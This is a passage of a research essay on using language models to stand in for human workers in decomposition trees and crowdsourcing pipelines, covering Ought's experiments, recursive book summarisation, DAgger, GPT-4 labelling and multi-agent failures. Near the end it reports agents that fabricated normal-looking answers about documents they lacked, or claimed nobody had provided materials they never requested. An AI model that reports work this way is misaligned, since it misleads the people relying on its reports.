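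Evans and colleagues blamed the data more than the algorithms. The slow judgments were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, so it was hard to tell skill from luck. There were fewer than 2,500 questions of each type, too few for a model to learn from their wording. Two of the researchers tried to predict the answers by hand and did about as well as a simple model, which suggests the algorithms hadn't missed any obvious pattern. Ought reported that the project had taken about 400 hours of one founder's time for relatively little scientific gain. It decided to return to the problem only when it could use data from its own trees.

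### Why an imitator should know when to abstain

Evans and colleagues hoped for algorithms that "know what they know", meaning they are confident only where they have learned a reliable pattern. They did not expect to predict slow judgments accurately in general. Ought explained in its 2018 talk that this kind of confidence matters because an imitator taking many steps in a row must decide at each step whether to act or hand the context to a person. If it often acts when it should have handed over, one inappropriate action leads to another.

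Suppose a tree produces 100 contexts, 60 routine and 40 unusual. The imitator does what a person would do in 99% of the routine contexts but only half of the unusual ones, so it is right about 79% of the time overall. If it can recognise the unusual contexts and leave them to people, fewer than one mistake remains on average. If it can't tell them apart and hands over 40 contexts at random, people do just as much work but about 12 mistakes remain.

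An imitator's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how much labour it can save. Two imitators that are both right 79% of the time can save very different amounts, depending on whether their confidence tracks their accuracy.

### GPT-2 as a decomposer

In 2019 Ought used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to automate decomposition itself. One system worked on Complex Web Questions, a dataset with questions such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" It split each question into subquestions, sent those to Google, and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

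A second project trained GPT-2 on human demonstrations of how to break down numerical estimation questions. Ought had to put the demonstrations into a rigid format for GPT-2 to learn anything useful from them. For example, the demonstration for estimating the number of cells in a certain tiny frog consists of a formal version of the question, two subquestions (the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells), and an instruction to divide the first answer by the second. GPT-2's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time.

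Both figures come from a model far weaker than today's, and they measure different things. The 30% depends partly on Google and doesn't show whether a person would have made the same splits. The 15% counts only matches with one recorded split, though another, such as dividing the frog's mass by the mass of a cell, could be just as good. A low match rate could mean that the model splits badly or that there are many good ways to split.

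Ought also tried to forecast how much data it would need. Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that, for a range of tasks, each halving of a model's prediction error multiplies the data needed by a constant factor. If the factor is ten, cutting the error to a quarter takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. Ought estimated this factor for several ways of writing down the splits and used the results to choose one.

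The same update describes a wider problem with demonstrations. They are enough if a model can copy people exactly. Otherwise, its actions will differ from the recorded ones, and the recordings don't show which differences are harmless. Training then also needs a measure of which actions are better or worse, which people can supply by comparing answers. OpenAI later used both demonstrations and comparisons.

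### Book summaries: demonstrations, then comparisons

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained models to summarise entire novels with a tree. A program cut each book into passages of roughly 600 tokens (about 450 words), and a model summarised each passage. The same model then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and so on up to a single summary of the book. An average book had about 200 leaves and 20 nodes on the level above them, usually with two more levels above that. The worker at each node also saw earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some idea of the story so far.

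The program had already split the book, so the paid labelers recorded only their work at single nodes. In a demonstration, the labeler read the text at a node and wrote a summary. In a comparison, the labeler read two summaries by a model and chose the better one. The text at the leaves came from the book, while the text at higher nodes consisted of summaries written by the best available model.

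Using a model for the lower nodes saved a great deal of labour. A labeler took about 2.5 minutes to read a leaf and four to summarise it, so doing all 200 leaves by hand would take nearly 22 hours, while one person took a little over 13 hours to read and summarise the whole book. When a model wrote the lower summaries, a labeler could contribute at any height of the tree in 10 to 15 minutes.

Wu and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations. They then trained a reward model to predict which of two summaries a labeler would prefer, and used reinforcement learning to raise the summariser's score from that model. A penalty kept the summariser from drifting too far from the imitator. They rewarded each node separately, so the summariser got no credit for a leaf summary that made the level above easier.

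Once the imitator was reasonably good, comparisons were a better use of labelers' time than further demonstrations. On leaf passages, training on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons gave about the same quality as training on 10,000 demonstrations, and 10,000 of each gave clearly better quality than 20,000 demonstrations. Labelers also made comparisons about three times as fast as they wrote summaries.

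Wu and colleagues tested the models on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent for the models to have seen. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes received too. On average, the models' summaries were still significantly worse than the human ones. Among the largest models, those trained with reinforcement learning did significantly better than those trained only by imitation.

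The imitation model's summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* show a typical weakness. In the highest-rated of its nine attempts, two of the eight sentences are about a woman called Laura who has breast cancer. She presumably appears in one passage, and a worker who sees only summaries has little evidence of whether she matters to the rest of the book. The best summary from reinforcement learning keeps to the presidency.

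The imitator approximates what labelers write, including their habits and mistakes, but after reinforcement learning the model approximates what labelers prefer when they compare two options. At one point the model trained with reinforcement learning strongly tended to begin summaries by stating that someone "reflects", which is presumably not how the labelers wrote. Wu and colleagues therefore restarted each round from the latest imitator. For an experimenter who wants to know how a tree of hired summarisers would behave, the imitator is the better choice, even though the model trained with reinforcement learning writes better summaries.

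To save time, labelers usually worked through a book's opening passages in order, so they remembered text that the model trained to imitate them was not given at the same node. Wu and colleagues later listed this as a mistake, though they did not expect it to affect the results.

### Compounding error

Labelers rated the summaries of whole books well below the summaries at any single level. Some loss is unavoidable, because each level inherits the mistakes of the levels beneath it. Imitation adds another source of loss. The imitator is trained on contexts that arose while earlier workers, human or model, were acting. Its own actions may lead to contexts unlike any of these, where it has not learned what to do.

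The simplest case is a chain of T steps. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in contexts like those in the record. In the worst case, one mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and every later step is wrong too. A mistake at the first step then costs T steps, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most

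ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound of this type. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the imitator's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most ε × T². With ε at 0.1% and a chain of 100 steps (T = 100), an imitator that recovered at once from every mistake would take 0.1 wrong steps on average. In the worst case, where it never recovers from its first mistake, the average is about 5, and doubling the length of the chain roughly quadruples it.

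The usual remedy is to collect fresh human labels in the contexts that the imitator itself produces. In DAgger, or dataset aggregation (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), the current imitator runs, a person records what they would have done in each context it reached, and the developers add these labels to the data and train again. After enough rounds, the training data includes the contexts that the imitator's own mistakes lead to. If the imitator can recover from a single mistake with limited added loss, its expected loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, instead of T squared.

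Errors spread less in a tree than in a chain because the workers are isolated. A badly chosen subquestion spoils the contexts beneath it, but it doesn't affect neighbouring branches unless a worker passes something to them. The earlier tree of 88,573 nodes splits three ways for ten levels. If each mistake ruins everything below it, mistakes are independent, and ε is 0.1%, about 1% of the nodes would be wrong or ruined on average, compared with about 99% of the steps in a chain of the same size. Copies of one model may well violate the independence assumption. In a tree, a node's chance of being wrong or ruined is roughly proportional to the number of levels above it, which grows slowly even as the tree becomes very large.

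Isolation does less to stop problems that pass up the tree. Each new version of the summariser produces slightly different leaf summaries, so the nodes above receive text that differs from their training data. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. It doesn't depend on rare mistakes, because every node above the leaves receives model-written text in every book. Wu and colleagues didn't measure the size of the effect, but they generally found that more training on leaves improved the ratings one level up.

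They therefore began with the opening passages of each book, then added the node directly above them, and only later trained on whole trees. A model trained only on the opening part of each tree did about as well on full books as one trained on whole trees, and their final full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. They had no good explanation and couldn't rule out a bug or chance.

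Iterated amplification already does part of what DAgger does. The expert keeps working with the current version of X, so H′ has recent examples of how the expert reacts to the kind of replies X now gives. But the expert asks all the subquestions, so if H′ asks a poor one, there is no record of what the expert would do next. This gap probably didn't show up in the toy problems, because a script's subquestions are easy to predict. Human subquestions would be harder to predict. A developer could close the gap by sometimes letting H′ begin and asking the person to continue.

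Fresh labels are also less reliable in strange contexts. Wu and colleagues found that labelers agreed less when the text was less coherent. People may therefore have no clear view of what to do in the contexts where an imitator most needs guidance.

Some mistakes leave the worker above with a context that looks normal. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the model summarised this as a request for "her hand in marriage". The labelers judged each summary against the text at its node, so they would have counted a chapter summary that repeated the proposal as accurate. More labels at that node wouldn't help. Wu and colleagues would have liked workers to be able to consult the book, but GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

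### Copying the steps or copying the answers

Whether to imitate the steps or distil the tree depends on what a developer wants to keep:

| | Imitating the steps | Distilling the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Training example | One context and one action | A root question and its final answer |
| Work needed for a new question | The whole tree | One model answers directly |
| What a reviewer can read | Every node | Only the answer |
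| Main risk | Contexts that nobody recorded | A different method that happens to give the same answers in training |

Decomposition trees grow exponentially, so running a large one in full takes too much compute even if each imitator uses little. This favours distillation. In 2018, Ought expected that large trees would never be run in full and that a fast model would instead learn to approximate their answers. It added that imitation alone probably wouldn't be enough to train this model, and that reinforcement learning, adversarial training and tools for inspecting the network would also be needed.

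Christiano and colleagues saw a further advantage in distillation. Splitting a problem into independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole, and a distilled model is free to find a better method than the one the expert demonstrated. But this freedom also removes the main reason for using trees, which is that a person can review each small step. The recorded steps show how the training answers were produced, but a reviewer can learn little from them about how the distilled model reaches its own answers.

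Repeating the process eases this trade-off. Each round distils only one level of splitting, and H or H′ produces the training answers with a few copies of X, so a person can still read the team's work even if X is opaque. Whether that is enough depends on whether the person notices when X's replies are wrong. The test in the shortest-path script made wrong replies easy to notice.

Wu and colleagues used a single model at every node, but they did not distill the tree into a model that goes directly from book to summary. Such a model would have needed a much longer context window and saved little computation, since most of the work is at the leaves. Keeping the tree also let a reader trace an isolated fact in the final summary back to the passage it came from.

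### Decomposers that never saw a person split a question

A model can also learn to split questions without human demonstrations. In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) worked with questions that need facts from two places, such as "What profession do H. L. Mencken and Albert Camus have in common?" They gathered about 10 million simple questions from the web and, for each hard question, had a program find two simple ones that resembled it but differed from each other. These pairs were often poor splits, so the researchers used them only as examples of what a split looks like, and trained a model to translate hard questions into that style and back.

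One model split each question into subquestions, a second answered them, and a third combined the answers. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, the score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 77.0 to 80.1. An earlier method that relied on human-written splits and hand-made rules reached 79.8, so the human splits offered no advantage here.

Perez and colleagues also tested why the subquestions helped. The last model scored 77.8 when it received only the short answers to them, 80.1 when it received the full sentences that contained those answers, and 80.2 when it received the same sentences without the subquestions. The gain came from finding the relevant sentences in the text, which is a narrower job than workers have in a tree of people.

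A decomposer of this kind can work well in a product, where success means more correct answers. But it has no connection to the human policy, and it could split questions in ways that no worker would think of or understand. An experimenter who puts it into a tree learns whether some way of splitting the question works, but not whether hired people would find that way. Learning that requires a model trained on what people did, or a test against people.

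## What happened when models took over pipelines built for human workers?

The most direct way to test a model as a stand-in is to rerun a workflow that people have already carried out. Crowdsourcing research offers many of these. Since about 2010, researchers have designed pipelines, like those TurKit ran on Mechanical Turk, in which a program passes small tasks to workers in a set order and combines their results. A pipeline is like a decomposition tree whose designer has already chosen the splits. Because the workers rarely decide how to divide the problem, a rerun mostly tests whether a model can do their work of answering, rewriting and checking.

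### Six pipelines as a course assignment

Wu, Zhu and colleagues had students rebuild six published crowdsourcing workflows with language models for *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (2023), which they presented at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, in 2025. The models could do some of what crowd workers do, but their success varied with how well the student understood what models can do, the skills a step required, and whether the step suited a worker who reads and writes text.

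*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 107 papers on crowdsourcing pipelines and chains of prompts. It reports that models tend to need more explicit instructions than crowd workers, though vague instructions confuse both. A web form can force a person to choose from a list, whereas a prompt has to describe the format in words. Models also struggle when one prompt makes several demands. Some of the reviewed work suggests that models are better than people at producing something deliberately unlike an example, because people tend to anchor on the example.

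Three of the students' designs were versions of the same pipeline, Find-Fix-Verify. Students had mixed views on whether the results were better than those of a single prompt. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) attributes the variation in the assignment to the complexity of the tasks, but the prompt writer matters too. If one student's version of a pipeline fails, the model may be unable to do the work, or the student may have explained it badly. An experimenter who puts a model into a decomposition tree faces the same ambiguity at every node.

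### Find-Fix-Verify, step by step

Find-Fix-Verify comes from Soylent, a 2010 writing tool that used crowd workers to shorten text, such as the sentence "The committee met on Tuesday in order to discuss the matter of the budget."

1. Find. Several workers mark passages that could be shorter. Three mark "in order to", two mark "the matter of the budget", and one marks "on Tuesday". Only passages that at least two workers marked go forward, so "on Tuesday" stays as it is.
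2. Fix. Other workers rewrite the marked passages. They replace "in order to" with "to". For the second passage, one worker writes "the budget" and another writes "money".
3. Verify. A third group votes on the rewrites and rejects any that break the grammar or change the meaning. The majority rejects "money".

The program then combines the surviving edits into versions of different lengths, and the user picks one with a slider. Workers don't have to rewrite the passages they choose, and they can't approve their own rewrites.

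Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model. They had to give the model ten sentences at a time because long texts exceeded its input limit. Soylent's workers could edit, merge or delete a passage in one step, but the model did better with a separate prompt for each operation. It also invented passages that weren't in the text and altered quotations, so the researchers added ordinary code to catch these errors and check that each replacement was shorter.

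The verification step caused the most trouble. The model's edits were mostly fluent, so checking their grammar mattered less than it had with people. But the model had difficulty judging whether an edit had changed the meaning, which is the more important check. This is Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' impression from building the system, and they didn't measure it.

A blind comparison of the crowd and model versions covered the five texts that Soylent's developers had used. The crowd had made 42 edits to phrases and 12 to whole sentences, while the model made 12 to phrases and 36 to sentences. Only the crowd introduced grammatical errors. Both versions sometimes left abrupt transitions because workers edited parts of the text separately. A typical run took under two minutes with the model, whereas Soylent's runs took between 44 minutes and about eight hours.

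The model would satisfy anyone who just wants shorter text, but the rerun would mislead someone studying how a crowd shortens it. The model mostly reworked whole sentences, whereas the crowd mostly trimmed phrases.

### Rebuilding the pipeline around the model

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also rebuilt Cascade, which sorts a list of items into a tree of categories, and Mechanical Novel, which writes a short story by revising it repeatedly. Each pipeline needed changes:

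| Pipeline | With human workers | Changes for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | A worker suggests categories for eight items at a time | One item per prompt, because the model lumped items together; code deletes categories that contain "and", "or", commas or slashes |
| Find-Fix-Verify | A worker can edit, merge or delete | A separate prompt for each; code catches invented passages, altered quotations and replacements that aren't shorter |
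| Mechanical Novel | Workers choose which scenes to revise and vote for the best suggestion | The program goes through the scenes in turn; extra prompts reject suggestions that repeat earlier ones, that the story already follows, or that are really new story text |

The researchers changed Mechanical Novel because the model's suggestions lacked variety. It kept making generic ones, such as adding more detail to the story. When the researchers listed earlier suggestions and told the model to avoid them, it seemed to imitate them more. They had better results when they let the model suggest freely and used separate prompts to filter out repeats, although this removed nearly half the suggestions. With people, asking several workers is enough to get different ideas.

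The rebuilt Cascade never left an item out of its tree, whereas about 84% of the trees that the model made from a single prompt were missing at least one. Cascade needed almost 19,000 calls to the model on average. In a vote among 200 Mechanical Turk workers, the rebuilt Mechanical Novel beat a story from a single prompt by 112 to 88 overall and by 137 to 63 on originality, but lost slightly on plot and coherence. These results are evidence that splitting the work can help a model, but they don't show how the model compares with people, because the researchers ran Cascade on different lists from the original crowd's and didn't include the crowd's stories in the vote.

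In all three reruns, the researchers replaced the human workers with a model and also changed the contexts, because the model didn't act as a person would in the original ones. Any difference in the results may therefore come from the model or from the new contexts.

If the aim is to choose between a human pipeline and a model pipeline, I think it's fair to compare versions that each suit their workers, since the original pipelines were also tuned to people's weaknesses. But if the model version is meant to be evidence about a human tree, the person and the model need to face the same contexts, even if this puts the model at a disadvantage.

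No one seems to have published a rerun of these pipelines with models from 2025 or 2026. Some of the changes would probably be unnecessary now. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues split long texts and cut Mechanical Novel's stories from six scenes to four because gpt-3.5-turbo could read so little at once. Newer models can read far more, but it is less clear whether they would offer more varied suggestions or judge changes of meaning better.

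### GPT-4 against 415 Mechanical Turk workers

Labelling is a simpler job and allows a cleaner comparison, because the person and the model can receive the same instructions and an expert can mark both. Many early studies reported that GPT-4 labelled data better than crowd workers. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, thought these comparisons were unfair. Several had used public datasets that the model might have seen in training. Many had compared GPT-4 with individual workers, although labelling projects normally collect several labels for each item and remove careless workers.

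He and colleagues therefore ran a careful human pipeline on new material. They took 200 abstracts of biomedical papers published in 2022 or later, after GPT-4's training data ended, and cut them into 3,177 segments. Workers labelled each segment as background, purpose, method, finding or other. To qualify, they needed at least 3,000 approved tasks and had to pass a test. The researchers posted the abstracts in four batches, checked samples after each batch, and barred workers who did badly. Twenty workers labelled each segment in a basic interface and another 20 in a more advanced one, for a total of 127,080 labels from 415 people. A pathologist also labelled every segment, and the researchers used her labels as the correct answers.

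| Labels from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowd, majority vote, basic interface | 47.7% |
| Crowd, majority vote, advanced interface | 44.2% |
| Crowd, best method of combining labels | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | 83.6% |
| A computer scientist who knew the task well | 85.9% |
| Crowd and GPT-4, best method of combining labels | 87.5% |

The majority vote did badly because most workers were right only 20% to 30% of the time, and random guessing among five labels is right 20% of the time. He and colleagues tried seven other ways of combining the labels, most of which estimate how reliable each worker is. The best, One-Coin Dawid-Skene, starts with a guess at the correct labels and estimates each worker's accuracy from how often they agree with it. It then improves the guess by giving accurate workers more weight, and repeats the two steps until the labels stop changing.

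The weights assume that a worker is right with probability p and otherwise picks one of the four wrong labels at random. A vote for a label then multiplies the odds of that label, compared with any other, by 4p / (1 − p). The worker's weight is the logarithm of this number, which is zero for a worker who guesses at random. A worker who is right 30% of the time has a weight of about 0.5, and one as accurate as GPT-4 has a weight of 3.0, so GPT-4's vote would count nearly six times as much. A majority vote gives all workers the same weight, so the near-random workers outvote the accurate ones.

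Discarding the labels of everyone the researchers had barred also helped. This removed 152 of the 415 workers, even though all of them had passed the test. The researchers spent $122 on GPT-4 and $4,508 on the workers. Setting up and running GPT-4 took two days, compared with several weeks for the workers.

The prompt mattered here as well. An earlier study had found GPT-4 worse at this kind of labelling than a smaller model trained for it. In their own study, He and colleagues noticed that the earlier study's prompt had left out the rest of the abstract, so GPT-4 had less context than the human workers. They gave GPT-4 the whole abstract and the workers' full instructions.

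### Mixing people and GPT-4

He and colleagues also added GPT-4 to the crowd as one more worker. When they combined its labels with those from the advanced interface, accuracy rose to 87.5% with one method and 87.0% with another. The improvement came mainly from segments that report findings, of which the best crowd method recognised 85% and GPT-4 78%. GPT-4 did better on the other labels.

This is encouraging for hybrid trees, but the other 14 of the 16 combinations of interface and method did worse than GPT-4 alone. Even after the researchers discarded the barred workers' labels and included GPT-4's, the eight methods averaged 74.4% on the advanced interface, and a simple majority vote reached only 58.3%. The researchers could tell which two combinations worked because the pathologist had labelled every segment. A project without such labels would have had no reliable way to choose a combination,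 so using GPT-4 alone would have been safer.

The 87.5% is also higher than the computer scientist's score, so it is close to the limit of what this test can measure. When He and colleagues examined a sample of GPT-4's disagreements with the pathologist, they judged the text itself to be ambiguous in 41% of them.

The experiment tests labelling, which is work done at the leaves of a decomposition tree. Nobody in it splits a question or judges whether an answer from a lower node makes sense. The result supports using a model at nodes where the worker picks from a short list of options, but it gives little evidence about other nodes.

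### Why was there a person in the loop?

Kenneth Huang, who also worked on the GPT-4 comparison, leads a group at Pennsylvania State University that has studied interactive crowd-powered systems, which recruit people over the internet to respond to a user almost immediately. *On replacing humans with human simulators in human-in-the-loop systems* (2025), a chapter from the group, examines whether a model would serve the purposes for which designers included people in these systems. It compares two projects with smart speakers that can chat about any topic, one with human workers behind the speaker and one with a language model. In both, conversations were cut short and the speaker misheard people, so replacing the workers did not solve those problems. The model also caused problems that people rarely cause, and people caused problems that the model rarely does.

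Two projects are limited evidence, but the question of why people were used also matters for decomposition trees. Ought cared whether people had endorsed each step, and a model can write an equally good reply at a node without anyone having endorsed it. If the person was only there to supply a label, replacing them with a model loses very little.

### When the human workers use models too

All these comparisons assume that the answers in the human arm come from people. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an early test of this assumption, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. It also pointed out that human answers can't serve as the standard for judging models if models wrote them.

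Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured the problem again in July and August 2025 with a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They recorded keystrokes and flagged participants who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted text for every open question, or who admitted using a model. On Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, they flagged four of 50 people (8%). On Mechanical Turk they flagged 41 of 49 (83.7%), even though all 49 had approval rates above 98%. About 40% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

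These flags can be wrong, since a few people may write their answers elsewhere and paste them in, and others may retype what a model wrote. Xu and Malkin couldn't verify who had used a model, and with only 50 people, the share on Prolific could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. But such errors can't explain the large gap between the platforms. When copy and paste was blocked on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use models, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

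Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used a more direct method in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They asked Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to share their chat histories and their records of completed studies. The resulting data covered 408 workers and 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. They then used a language model to label whether chats during a study had contributed to the answers. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 88 of 100 studies.

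ChatGPT had helped with only 1.00% of submissions, and the share didn't rise over the three years, but 68.4% of the workers had used it at least once. The heaviest 5% of users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, though the published totals suggest that even they used it for only about one submission in 18. The true share of AI-assisted submissions could be higher, because about three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose chats Sehgal and colleagues couldn't see. It could also be lower among Prolific workers as a whole, because the study included only regular ChatGPT users.

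The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different work. A medical abstract that needs summarising is easy to paste into a chatbot, while most of the submissions that Sehgal and colleagues observed came from a wide mix of studies. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks. A node in a decomposition tree, where a worker reads for several minutes and writes a reply, resembles the summarising task more than a quick opinion poll. I would therefore expect the rate of assistance to exceed 1% in a tree of hired strangers, even on Prolific.

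Researchers often don't notice when crowd workers submit answers written by models. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), only 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers said they had seen such answers, and most of those had relied on the writing style. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that others had missed them. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found markedly more machine-written answers in surveys run after 2022 than in earlier ones. The threat of losing payment does little to deter workers, because requesters paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues could check on tasks that banned AI.

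Programs that complete whole studies without a person are still rare, making up at most about 1% of respondents on most platforms. But *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) warns that this may be out of date, because earlier demonstrations mostly needed commercial services or considerable technical skill.

### What this does to a comparison

If a share m of the answers in the human arm come from the model under test, the measured gap between people and the model is (1 − m) times the true gap. If people are right 60% of the time and the model 84%, the true gap is 24 points. With 1% of the answers from the model, the human arm scores 60.2%, a negligible change. With 8%, it scores 61.9%. With 83.7%, the share Xu and Malkin flagged on Mechanical Turk, it scores 80.1%, and an experimenter would conclude that the model closely matches people.

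The formula assumes that people who use a model pass on its answers faithfully, but they may not. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected model users got a multiple-choice comprehension question right 67.4% of the time, against 90.9% for everyone else, although the chatbots the researchers tried all answered it correctly. These people may have used a model for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest, in which case the human arm can look worse than either real people or the model. The suspected model answers were also longer, covered more themes and resembled each other more closely than the rest. In a tree that relies on different workers noticing different things, contamination would therefore make human answers look less varied than they really are.

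He and colleagues collected their labels in August and September 2023 and couldn't rule out that some workers had used a model. I doubt many did. Pasting each segment into a good model should have produced far better accuracy than the 20% to 30% that most workers achieved, and the researchers designed the interface so that labelling a segment took only seconds. If a few workers did use one, the crowd's score would be too high, and the real gap between the crowd and GPT-4 would be larger than reported.

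A new comparison between models and human workers can use old human data or collect new data, and each option has a drawback. Answers collected before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, such as Soylent's edits or the decompositions that Ought's participants wrote in 2019, almost certainly came from people. But if they have been published, a newer model may have seen them in training. He and colleagues avoided that problem by using new abstracts, which meant hiring new workers at a time when workers could ask a model for help. Watching people work in person would remove most of the doubt about who wrote the answers, but it would give up the cheap and plentiful labour that made crowdsourcing attractive.

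## How do model workers and human workers fail differently?

Workers in a decomposition tree answer questions, split them, combine the replies, and sometimes judge whether another worker's step is sound. The crowdsourcing reruns mostly tested answering. People and models make mistakes in all four jobs, but their mistakes often differ.

The most detailed records of human workers come from Ought's experiments between 2018 and 2020. The records of model workers come from question-answering tests and from logs of multi-agent systems, in which several instances of a model divide up a task and send each other messages. None of these studies gave people and models the same tree, so they show which mistakes each kind of worker makes, but not which kind makes more.

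### Splitting a question

In late 2018, Ought ran seven sessions with Mosaic, six of them on reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Most sessions ended with unfinished trees, because a tree needed at least six times as long as one person working alone. Ought thought the participants could have solved many or all of the questions with more time.

Some of this overhead is unavoidable, since every new worker has to read a context before acting. The rules added more overhead. Workers generally had 90 seconds per node, and Ought concluded that the frantic pace might be making the problems harder than necessary. It came to prefer a limit on text, such as 400 characters in and out, which also forces people to split problems. The participants also lacked shared habits, and hadn't settled, for example, whether a worker with time left in the budget should use it or hand it back.

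Ought expected good ways of splitting up tasks to develop with practice, and in 2019 it tested this with a game. A judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, and one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question produced two rival answers, and another judge chose between them in the same way.

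The players found tactics, but many suited only this game and these reviews. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to work intensively on strategies. The trees also grew out of control. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for 42 subquestions, and after more than two months the tree still had no answer. Ought then changed the game so that the two experts agreed to explore a single branch and conceded the rest.

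Models need no recruiting and can start splitting questions at once. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a model running small decomposition trees. The model first writes a list of subquestions. Fresh calls to the same model, each of which sees only one subquestion, answer those that don't depend on missing answers. The model then fills the answers into the remaining subquestions and repeats the process until it has what it needs. A last call receives the original question with all the subquestions and answers. For example, when asked which of two bands formed first, the model asked when each had formed.

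Most of the model's splits were sensible, but it sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question. For example, "Did the other band have more?" can't be understood on its own, unlike "How many members did Guster have?" When such a subquestion went unanswered, the model sometimes asked it again in a form that was still unanswerable. A person can write the same bad subquestion, but will presumably name the band if the reply is "which band?"

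Multi-agent systems often repeat steps that an agent has already completed. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven such systems into 14 types, and this repetition was the most frequent, at 15.7% of failures. Grouped more broadly, faults in the system's design accounted for about 44% of the failures, agents misunderstanding or ignoring one another for 32%, and poor checking for 24%.

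Stronger models still get stuck like this. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent had its own documents and tools and could reach the others only by message. Some agents kept asking a peer for something the peer had already said was unavailable. In some teams, the agents asked each other questions in circles and never submitted anything.

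Models also split work unnecessarily. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MS-Eval* with 166 office tasks. They judged in advance that a single model could handle 77 of them efficiently and that the other 89 called for helpers. They then measured how often the model used helpers on the 77 and how often it used none on the 89. The model delegated too much when the rules made it consult a planner first, and too little when it could choose freely among general-purpose helpers.

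Most of the open-weight models that Ding and colleagues tested solved more tasks and needed fewer steps with helpers, but they cost more to run. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, cost more with helpers and did worse. Every model ran in Kimi Code, a program made by the developer of one of the open models, instead of its own developer's tools, so the results don't show that closed models delegate badly in general.

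Whether splitting helps depends partly on the task. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that helpers tend to be useful when the parts of a task have few links between them, while a single agent often does better on tightly linked work. Adding more agents or more levels didn't reliably help. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 split small arithmetic problems such as (3 + 4) × (5 − 2) into exactly the three expected steps when told to, but it also got every answer right without splitting. A company would consider those steps a waste, but someone who uses trees for oversight might still want them because a reviewer can check them.

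People in Mosaic asked subquestions because they couldn't answer without them, or because the rules left them too little time. For the agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, whether they asked for help depended more on the wording of the task than on need. In the legal scenarios, a lead agent lacked documents that a peer held. The lead usually wrote to the peer if the instructions named it. Otherwise, the lead often contacted nobody, even though it could list its peers, and wrote its draft without the documents. Some leads then reported that nobody had provided them. A small change to the wording of a question could therefore change the shape of the tree beneath it.

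### Answering a leaf

Ought found that even skilled, well-trained participants sometimes misread the question or the text in leaf subtasks, so it planned to give the same subtask to several people and let them vote. Voting works if people make mistakes on different subtasks, which is likely when someone misreads a word but less likely when the question is confusing.

A model's advantage over a human worker is its breadth of knowledge. The model that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used correctly answered 72.8% of 1,200 questions, on subjects ranging from bands to school science, without worked examples, reasoning or lookup. Half of the questions had only two options, so guessing would also have earned a substantial score. Still, few hired workers could match the model's score from memory, and models have improved a lot since 2023.

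A model at a leaf typically fails by answering a question that it has no means of answering. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents ask a peer to analyse a document that only the asker had. Some peers replied that they didn't have it, but others made assumptions based on their own instructions and sent back a normal-looking answer. In the runs that Cemri and colleagues classified, 6.8% of the failures came from an agent continuing when it should have asked for clarification.

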